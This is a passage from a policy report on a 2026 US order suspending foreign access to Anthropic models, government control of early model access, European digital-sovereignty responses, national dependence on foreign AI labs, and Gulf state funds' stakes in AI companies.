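Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises. Customers got no protection against this, and Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

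### Who gets new models first?

Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gives officials a gentler way to see new models early. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-intelligence service, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack and defend computers. A lab can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. After that, *trusted partners*, organisations that the lab and the government choose together, get access before the public does, mainly to help protect critical infrastructure.

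The programme is voluntary, but labs soon had reasons to take part. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Sam Altman wrote.

Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had taken over that choice (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official disputed this in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), saying that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can choose the early users without formally approving the release.

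The administration reviewed the detailed framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public hasn't seen it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the maker keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's 30 days, the lab must restrict its own employees' access, store the model securely and log everyone who uses it.

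No published document explains how a foreign government or company could become a trusted partner. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June were American, although their foreign employees could also use it. Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). American companies are confused too, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but they can at least lobby in Washington.

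Britain's experience isn't encouraging for other governments. Britain has memorandums with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its AI Security Institute has experience testing their models. But *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted an American review before the institute tested the two labs' new models. The official reason was that the labs are American companies. Britain's voluntary agreement with OpenAI offers little protection when Washington asks for something else. Chile and Estonia have even less reason than Britain to count on early access.

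### The rules in December 2026

As far as published documents show, foreigners can use American models over the internet without a licence. The Commerce Department has withdrawn the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The classification for model weights ended with the AI Diffusion Rule, and November's rule on rented computing power doesn't cover a ministry that uses a chatbot.

But Commerce could send another letter to Anthropic, or a first one to OpenAI, at any time. Running the model abroad probably wouldn't avoid the restrictions, since the June order also covered transfers within a foreign country. A government that hosted an American lab's model in a local data centre would keep its data in the country but might still lose access to the model.

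The order that created the trusted partner programme says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. However, a later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could send its June letter without contradicting the president. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that companies that stay out of the programme now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). A lab can legally decline to take part, but its lawyers would have to warn it about the June letter.

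### Was the problem the power or its use?

The government argues that a dangerous model can spread harm within hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that they used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Kessler denied that a phone complaint had prompted the letter and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. The government's argument supports having some emergency power, which Anthropic also wants.

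The published evidence doesn't show that there was an emergency. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the threat, and that other public models could do what had alarmed officials. Anthropic's later tests supported this, and it says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, and the government hasn't published evidence against them. If other models could do the same work, an attacker barred from Fable 5 could have used one of them instead.

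Several other objections concern how Commerce used its power. Kessler confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy didn't have to approve the letter, although they review ordinary licence applications. CEPA complains that the government disabled a model that American and British testers had reviewed before its release. Critics also suspect a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and was fighting the company in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, which made the security explanation harder to believe. Congress could address most of these complaints by requiring evidence, notice and an appeal.

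Some critics object to the government having this power at all. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government should have a "kill-switch" every time somebody finds a flaw, given that all software has flaws. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate it at home instead. A better procedure wouldn't resolve either objection. The lawyers who doubt that using a model is an export raise a narrower objection, which Congress could resolve by passing a law that grants the power.

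The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns above all that, until Congress acts, American developers have to assume the government can suspend their main products with little warning. The order gave ninety minutes' notice on a Friday evening, and lifting it didn't remove the precedent. But a statute could make suspensions more frequent, because officials would no longer have to fear losing in court. Foreign customers might get some notice and a clearer idea of the grounds, but their service would still depend on a decision in Washington.

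Some European politicians called the episode an American kill switch and a reason to develop their own AI. Christakis (2026) replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been mistaken or disproportionate but wasn't a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The facts mostly support him, since Americans lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to identify which employees and contractors are foreign nationals and which internal tools send requests to a frontier model. The second task is hard because a sales program may switch to the newest model automatically without anyone noticing. Spencer Fane adds that contracts should specify who pays when a government order removes a model and how quickly the supplier must provide a substitute.

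This is sensible advice for a company that wants to keep operating, but following it would change who suffers from another order. In June, Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so a ban on foreigners also affected American voters and businesses, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle quickly. If labs and their customers build reliable nationality checks, Commerce could cut off foreigners alone and would probably find it easier to leave the ban in place.

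## Does a partnership make a country dependent on a foreign lab?

A memorandum alone creates very little dependence. Chile could stop attending its monthly meetings with OpenAI and every public service would carry on as before. Dependence begins when a service relies on a lab's model that the government can't quickly replace. Many of the larger partnerships will probably reach that point. How serious this is depends on who runs the model, whose chips it runs on, and how much work it would take to leave.

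### Five tests of dependence

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) separates the American government's power to cut off a technology service from its power to obtain the data inside it. European politicians often treat the two as a single threat, but they come from different laws, and a safeguard against one may do nothing against the other, so each needs its own test. Three more tests cover the model weights, the chips and the cost of leaving.

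1. **Who can switch the system off?** The supplier can, and so can any government that can give the supplier orders. Washington can use sanctions as well as export controls. After it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had disconnected Khan, but later corrected this. Reports indicated that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.
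2. **Which governments can demand the data?** Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can make an American company hand over data that it controls abroad. Storing the data at home therefore doesn't settle the question. Encryption helps if only the customer has the key, but a model usually has to read a document unencrypted in order to summarise it.
3. **Who holds the weights?** Anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep running the model after its maker has left.
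4. **Who supplies and repairs the chips?** The answer is nearly always an American company. Chips that a country already has will keep working after a ban, so the harm builds up slowly as parts fail and the system can't grow.
5. **How long would it take to change supplier, and what would it cost?** Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course*, lists the work involved. Engineers may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace the login and monitoring systems and redo any fine-tuning, and the staff need new training.

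Governments probably underestimate the time needed to retrain staff when they change providers. If a ministry has 2,000 caseworkers and each needs two days of training, that is 4,000 working days, or about 18 years of one person's time. Tran points out that a state can have full legal authority over a service and still have no practical way to change its provider without disrupting the service.

### One benefits system, run four ways

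Suppose a ministry uses AI to read housing benefit claims, spot missing documents and draft letters, while a caseworker makes each decision. The ministry could buy this as an online service from an American lab, or have the lab's model run in a domestic data centre. It could also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run without its maker's servers, or buy from a lab in its own country.

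| Test | US lab's online service | US lab's model in a local data centre | Open-weight model on the state's own chips | National lab's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | The lab or the US government | The lab, the US government or the local operator | The state | The national lab or its government |
| Who can demand the data? | The home and US governments | The home government, and the US if the lab can reach the data | The home government | The home government, and the US if an American cloud hosts it |
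| Who holds the weights? | The lab | Usually the lab | The state | The national lab |
| Who supplies the chips? | The lab or its cloud company | The local operator, usually with American chips | The state, usually with American chips | The national lab, usually with American chips |
| What does leaving involve? | Rewriting software and retraining staff | The same, and perhaps ending a lease | Replacing the model but keeping the chips and data | Rewriting software, with few domestic rivals to choose from |
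| Would an order like June's stop it? | Yes | Probably | No | No |

The online service would stop at once only if it used a model named in the order. Anthropic's older models kept working in June 2026, so a ministry using one of those would have been unaffected. Being able to switch to an older model is therefore an easy form of protection, although a future order could cover more models.

The local data centre is a harder case. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the June order also covered any "in-country transfer" to a foreign person. If the lab runs the model itself, the caseworkers using it are foreign nationals, and the lab would have to shut them out as it shut out everyone else.

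If the ministry or a local company already had its own copy of the model, its lawyers could argue that continuing to use it involved no new transfer. No court has ruled on this. The lab would still have to stop sending new versions and might have to withdraw technical help. A local company that needs American chips would also be reluctant to defy the US government. Local hosting might therefore give the ministry time to switch to an alternative, if it has one.

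An order to a lab can't recall an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded. However, Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, warn that later updates and connections to outside services can gradually bring back foreign dependence. The ministry can refuse the updates, but its model will then age, and it must fix any weaknesses itself.

A national lab's model would also have kept running in June, because the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier. A French company's model, for example, would have stayed available even on an American company's cloud. But if the ministry itself were sanctioned, the cloud company would have to cut it off. A national lab can also fail or be sold. DeepMind began in London and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so a government that buys from a national lab might want the right to keep a copy of the weights after a sale.

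### How much control is enough?

Labs argue that a country can have meaningful control without owning the model. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." This fairly describes the benefits ministry's everyday use of the model, since the ministry would choose the tasks, the documents and the rules, but the lab can still turn the model off.

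G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, made a similar case at the same event in May 2025. He was discussing countries that use open-source models for particular jobs, such as government services, when other options cost too much, and said, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get." His remark therefore supports running an open-weight model on the state's own chips more strongly than a site like Stargate UAE, where OpenAI keeps control of the model.

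Critics say the word "sovereign" has become a sales label. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies selling "sovereignty-as-a-service", from clouds to language models, and cites the researcher Jang's warning that such products can hide a worldwide dependence on the United States. An index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, provides some evidence for this. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the sovereign AI projects it tracks have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those are American. According to the index, a country that builds data centres to escape American clouds mostly shifts its exposure to another layer of American technology.

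American cloud companies have changed their designs in response to the criticism. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft has to stop serving them, and Google offers a version of its cloud with no outside connection. Chavez is sympathetic to these efforts but concludes that they can only slow a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. Critics are right that the "sovereign" label promises too much, but a slower cutoff is worth paying for if the ministry can use the delay.

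A third group considers self-sufficiency a poor goal and prefers managed interdependence, in which a country chooses what to control and accepts some foreign dependence elsewhere. Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, put this into a mathematical model. A government divides a budget between data, compute, models and local norms. It also chooses its openness to foreign technology, *O*, from 0 (none) to 1 (highly connected). The benefits of openness are *g* ln(1 + *kO*), so they rise more slowly as *O* grows, while the cost of exposure rises steadily as *pO*. Setting the extra benefit equal to the extra cost gives the best level of openness:

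*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*

Here *α* is the weight that the government gives to sovereignty, *λ* is its sensitivity to risk, and *g* and *k* set the size of the benefits. With the invented values *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4, *λ* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, the best level of openness is 0.375. If a shock like June's convinces the government that exposure is 25% more harmful, *p* rises to 1 and openness should fall by a third, to 0.25. The main point of managed interdependence is that openness shouldn't fall to zero.

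However, the model separates spending at home from exposure abroad. In practice, a ministry with its own chips and a spare AI model would lose much less in a cutoff, so spending on compute should lower *p*. A country can use more foreign technology if it has a good fallback, but should be more careful than the formula implies if it doesn't.

Managed interdependence is the most realistic of the three positions, since even the United States depends on Taiwan's chip factories, and the machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands. But the term can also be used to excuse dependence, because it fits nearly any contract with a foreign lab. A fair test is whether the ministry has ever switched off the foreign model for a day and paid benefits without it.

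### Europe's response to the shutoff

Europe was already trying to reduce its dependence before Anthropic received the order on 12 June. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) found in January that the Trump administration's hostility towards the EU had sped up that effort. The European Commission proposed its main law on the subject, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

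The shutoff then gave politicians a concrete example. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. In a survey covered by TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* in August, three in four European businesses feared an American cutoff as much as a ransomware attack. The survey doesn't measure how likely a cutoff is.

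Officials asked for more American technology on safer terms. Leaders of the G7 countries reportedly discussed a scheme to restore access for vetted allies and companies. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, after France dropped its objections. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign. He mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and models, but did not get even an informal one.

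Reiners, writing for the think tank CEPA in October, thinks Europeans have overreacted. In his view, officials issued the June order hastily in response to a reported security flaw, using the only tool they had. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies. But he also wants Washington to guarantee access, because the fear of losing it is pushing Europe away from American AI and could make cheap Chinese models more attractive.

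Like Christakis, he is probably right about the motive in June. But the Khan case weakens the wider argument, because sanctions on one official or institution cost American companies almost nothing. The motive also matters less to a ministry than to a diplomat, because claimants would wait just as long for their money if Washington had cut off the system by mistake.

### What would a guarantee have to include?

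Before the shutoff, CEPA's *Tech 2030* had urged Washington to restore trust that it would not block transfers of advanced technology to Europe. The most detailed proposal for a guarantee is Chavez's. Under it, Washington could cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as the diversion of technology to banned users, the theft of model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and try lesser steps first. AI systems behind essential services, such as health care, would keep running throughout. If officials were worried about a model rather than a particular customer, they would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the danger.

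Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to justify barring all foreigners, and a benefits ministry would have had a good case for keeping its access. But the proposal includes a faster process for emergencies, and in June officials believed they were facing one. The protection the rules offer therefore depends largely on who decides what counts as an emergency. Chavez proposes testing the terms in deals under the American export programme and later putting them into law, because a president can revoke a promise made only by executive order.

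The US government has promised at least one buyer, the UAE, continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to US security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad", but it covers chips rather than models and is not legally binding. Still, breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing, and the EU has no comparable assurance.

The history of satellite navigation suggests that guarantees would not persuade Europe to stop building alternatives. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Chavez cites this as evidence that Washington can limit its own power. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a different lesson, noting that Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Both lessons seem right. Europe kept using GPS while it built Galileo,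 and it could do the same with American AI, although AI models, unlike a navigation system, need replacing every year to stay useful.

### Buying European

The Cloud and AI Development Act would use government purchasing to shift demand. It would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, starting with infrastructure located in the EU, and require public bodies to choose higher levels for more sensitive work. The wider plan aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament also want the law to help European technology companies grow. The law was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European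 Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) noted that several companies and groups, most of them non-European, consider it discriminatory.

The proposal may change less than its critics abroad fear. Warso and Irion (2026) find in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest level, because only work that helps preserve "public order" qualifies for a higher one. If regulators put the benefits system in that 70%, an American lab's model running in a Frankfurt data centre could meet the requirement, even though an order like June's would probably stop it.

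The higher levels have gaps as well. Warso and Irion think the second level allows "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers, although Chavez expects the middle levels to exclude them. The third level generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could make exceptions for countries it recognises. The assessment doesn't cover hardware, so even a service at the highest level could run on Nvidia chips.

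Leaving out hardware is a weakness, but including it might leave buyers with nothing that qualifies. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* notes that no European company can make AI chips comparable to Nvidia's. According to Steptoe, the EU wants spare capacity, expertise and bargaining power rather than independence in every layer. That aim is sensible, but the law's name overstates it.

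Europe also has to carry out its plans. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) finds that political commitment is growing faster than the technical, legal and administrative capacity behind it, while Washington threatens retaliatory trade sanctions. A ministry that has to choose a higher assurance level needs staff who can judge the suppliers, and a new law alone won't provide them.

### Are national models good enough?

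The best models from outside the United States and China are well behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a ranking in which the top 50 models all come from those two countries, with none from Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. Catching up would be extremely expensive. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a single training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

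But better training methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so after two years a lab needs only about an eighth as much to match the same result. A determined country can therefore keep building models that are a year or two behind the frontier. Those may be good enough for a benefits ministry, since they can easily read forms and draft letters. A cyber-defence agency has more reason to worry, because its opponents may be using the latest models.

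Instead of training a model from scratch, most countries fine-tune an open-weight model on local material, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs less than $10 million per model. This can be worthwhile for reasons largely unrelated to cutoffs. India's Sarvam covers languages that foreign labs have neglected, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes South Korean efforts to build models that don't equivocate about the country's history. In Britain, a group of companies is building an open-weight national model on a public supercomputer in Bristol, with release planned for late 2026.

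The best argument for Mistral and Cohere is that they have staff, customers and support contracts, which a ministry doesn't get by downloading a model's weights. Mistral already supplies France's armed forces. But it relies on Nvidia's chips, so a ministry that buys from it still depends on an American chipmaker, though not on an American lab. The ministry is still better off, because a lab can shut off a service in minutes, while a chip ban would take far longer to cause harm.

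### Chinese open-weight models

The strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes compared Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, with leading closed models on cyberattacks. One test used a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into fully. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

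These results probably exaggerate the gap for ordinary office work. Reiners describes Chinese models as performing about as well as American ones and costing much less to run, and Moonshot has released a stronger successor since July. Model quality is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the benefits ministry.

Running such a model takes serious hardware, though not a gigawatt campus. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, which allows a rough estimate:

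- $3 billion to $5 billion ÷ 100,000 = $30,000 to $50,000 per chip
- 64 chips × $30,000 to $50,000 = about $1.9 million to $3.2 million
- 64 chips × 2.17 kilowatts, the rate planned for Loughton = about 140 kilowatts

A small buyer would pay more per chip, and a busy ministry would need several copies, a backup site and engineers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a system serving a whole government and its critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a lot for a small country but a tiny fraction of Stargate UAE's $30 billion.

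A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model would depend on China mainly for newer models. China could stop its companies from publishing their weights, and the ministry's model would then slowly fall behind. But Beijing can't switch off a copy the ministry already has, and a copy on an isolated network sends no data abroad. South Korea's data-protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek over user data sent overseas, but that risk comes from using a company's own service. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and it is hard to rule out hidden flaws in a model somebody else trained, so a government would need its own testers.

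Washington could also make open-weight models harder to obtain. After reports in July that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral published a defence of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to officials that week. They may have sincere security concerns, but they would also gain customers from restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them, since any website or cloud that offers a model today could stop.

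### Several suppliers and shared computers

A ministry can also spread the risk. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably frontier labs under different governments, and an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice, that means pairing an American lab with a Chinese one, which many ministries won't accept. Two American labs would protect the ministry if one of them failed or raised its prices, but the US government could cut off access to both. For an EU country, a European supplier would be the obvious compromise, even if its model was a little worse.

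Using several suppliers costs more because engineers have to keep the software working with each model and test the results. The ministry can save money by keeping the fallback small. In an outage, it could process urgent claims first and leave the polished letters for later. Warso and Irion want the EU to make several suppliers the default in public contracts, and the American government has given its national-security agencies similar advice.

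Shared computing would help countries that can't afford their own. The EU plans four or five AI "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Their combined 400,000 to 500,000 chips would be fewer than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to Colossus 2, so they wouldn't put Europe level with the leading American labs. But they could run a great many trained models. The proposal's text, available from the Council of the EU, lists businesses and researchers as the intended users, so a benefits ministry would need a separate arrangement. Members would also have to agree in advance who gets priority in a crisis, when everyone would want the same chips.

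### Hedging between Washington and Beijing

Some governments want to avoid choosing between American and Chinese technology. Singapore is the clearest example, since it uses both and has a S$300 million commitment from OpenAI. An order against an American model would hurt Singapore less than it would hurt a country that used only that model, because Singapore's engineers already know the alternatives.

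Using a mixture of models doesn't protect a country's supply of chips. Singapore's access to Chinese AI gave it no way around Washington's November licence requirement for its locally owned data centres, because China has few comparable chips to sell. Nothing suggests that Washington meant the requirement as a punishment for using Chinese models.

The UAE has less freedom to hedge because it gave up some Chinese ties for American chips, although it can fall back on its own open-weight Falcon models. It has also become a supplier by financing a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. India gains capacity without paying for all of it, but now has to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi as well as Washington.

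According to Reiners, the EU and Canada instead want to improve their bargaining position together and explore alternatives to American AI. Canada has Cohere and the EU has Mistral, so each could offer the other a second supplier outside the US and China. Neither has an alternative to Nvidia, but together they would be a customer that Nvidia, and therefore the US government, would not want to lose.

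## Who holds a lab to account when governments are its customers and investors?

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, which is building OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that owns part of OpenAI, and the Abu Dhabi government is an OpenAI customer. A state in this position can influence a lab in several ways, but it may lose money if anyone restrains the lab. The United States has a similar conflict, because it regulates the labs, buys from them and has discussed owning shares in one. Most other partner governments have little influence, since they come to depend on a lab without gaining any right to inspect it.

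### Conflicts between a state's roles

A government that both regulates a lab and buys from it can use its official powers to win a commercial argument, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in early 2026. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which warns the military and its contractors not to rely on a supplier. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The court held the government to account, but by then Anthropic's customers had spent nearly six months wondering whether to leave.

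Anthropic evidently expects more trouble from regulators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its stance on safety. A more timid lab might avoid such action by keeping quiet about risks.

A government that wants to host a lab's data centre has a reason to relax rules that the lab dislikes. Britain's copyright law, for example, was apparently among OpenAI's reasons for pausing Stargate UK. There is no evidence that Britain has changed its rules in response. But if ministers did relax them, they could point to a new data centre in north-east England, while the writers and musicians who lost out would be scattered across the country.

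A government that owned shares in a lab would have a direct financial interest in a company it regulates. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of the company and wants other labs to do the same. The idea grew out of a "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 to share the gains from AI, according to the think tank American Action Forum. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March funding round, 5% would be worth about $43 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would then have a stake in the outcome.

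The offer of shares would create a conflict of interest, because the government also regulates the labs. Tom's Hardware notes that the offer became public days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. Altman had reportedly raised it with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had just barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. If only OpenAI handed over shares, the government would profit from treating OpenAI's rivals harshly. Including every lab would remove that incentive, but the government would still earn more if it let labs release models quickly. The talks were at a very early stage in July, and no other lab had indicated that it would take part.

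Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would use a one-time tax to take 50% of the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and place it in a public fund with votes and board seats (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks called it a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The bill would give the public real power over the labs, which a 5% stake would not. It would also make public income depend far more on companies that the government is supposed to restrain, so it would need a safety regulator with no claim on the fund's profits.

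In Abu Dhabi, the state hosts a lab's computers and buys its services as well as owning a stake in it. A lab with a large site in a country has more to lose by refusing its government's requests. Nine months after announcing Stargate UAE, OpenAI was adapting a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government to fit the country's speech restrictions. The timing doesn't prove that the data centre led to the concession.

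A lab's customer can also be one of its owners. Mubadala, a sovereign investor, agreed in November to use OpenAI's models to analyse its investments. It is also a founding partner of MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI, so it benefits slightly when OpenAI's sales rise, including sales to Mubadala itself. This probably has little effect on Mubadala's choice of supplier, because one contract barely changes the value of a company as large as OpenAI, and MGX also owns shares in OpenAI's rivals.

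MGX's first fund also holds shares in Khazna, which put up the buildings for Stargate UAE, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. If OpenAI and Khazna disagreed about rent or who should pay for a delay, the fund would have a financial interest in both sides. Other shareholders in either company would reasonably want to know how the two companies settle such disputes.

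### What the state-backed funds own

Abu Dhabi conceived the fund MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has also backed Anthropic. The table lists the main investments reported in the news, though state funds don't publish all their holdings.

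| Investor and lab | Reported investments | Who controls the votes? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX in Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round and bought more in the November 2026 share sale | Seven co-founders hold 50.1% | Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*; Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) |
| QIA in Anthropic | Joined a $13 billion round in 2025 and the $65 billion round in 2026 | As above | EnterpriseAM; Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* |
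| MGX in OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026, after several earlier investments | – | Varghese |
| MGX in xAI | Joined a $20 billion round; also holds shares in SpaceX, which now owns xAI | Elon Musk holds 85.1% in SpaceX | Varghese; Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) |

These amounts are for whole funding rounds, and each fund supplied only part of the money. MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake had a paper gain of about $20 billion at the close of trading on 19 November. The stake must therefore be worth more than $20 billion, or over 2% of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation of its May round. The share could be smaller if the stock market values the company more highly.

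A 2% stake would give MGX almost no formal say. According to its *Form S-1*, Anthropic gives a company owned by its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Everyone else shares the remaining 49.9%, so a 2% holder would have about 1% of the votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the board. MGX's shares probably carry votes, because the non-voting class belongs mainly to "strategic business partners" and MGX is a financial investor.

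*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that any four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can decide how to cast their joint vote. Abu Dhabi therefore can't direct the company, but neither can the pension funds and private savers who buy its shares.

OpenAI may soon take more Emirati money. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, MGX and other UAE funds were discussing an investment of up to $10 billion. The full amount would buy about 0.7% of OpenAI, which wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money. OpenAI had set the price itself instead of negotiating it with a lead investor, which suggests it wasn't desperate for any one fund's approval.

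However, investors can have influence even with few votes, because labs keep needing money. An executive who hopes to raise another few billion dollars from MGX next year has a reason not to offend its chairman. MGX is also in an unusual position among competitors because it owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute.

### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

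Anthropic had earlier opposed taking money from authoritarian states, according to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025). In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would "enrich dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, which drew on a leak to WIRED.

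QIA invested in Anthropic before the end of 2025 and MGX followed in February 2026. By June, MGX had stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which gave the UAE more exposure to private AI companies than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic continued to warn about authoritarian AI in a May 2026 policy paper, which argued that democracies must lead in building and using the technology and described how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects that the paper never mentions that Abu Dhabi, which he calls a repressive dictatorship, owns part of the company. Anthropic should have told its readers about the stake. Still, the investment doesn't by itself give Abu Dhabi powerful AI, because a small shareholder receives profits rather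 than model weights. A request from a large Gulf investor to loosen its rules or host its models in the Gulf would be a harder test for Anthropic.

### The argument for "democratic AI"

OpenAI goes further than Anthropic because it supplies Gulf governments as well as taking their money. Its case for doing so relies on four claims.

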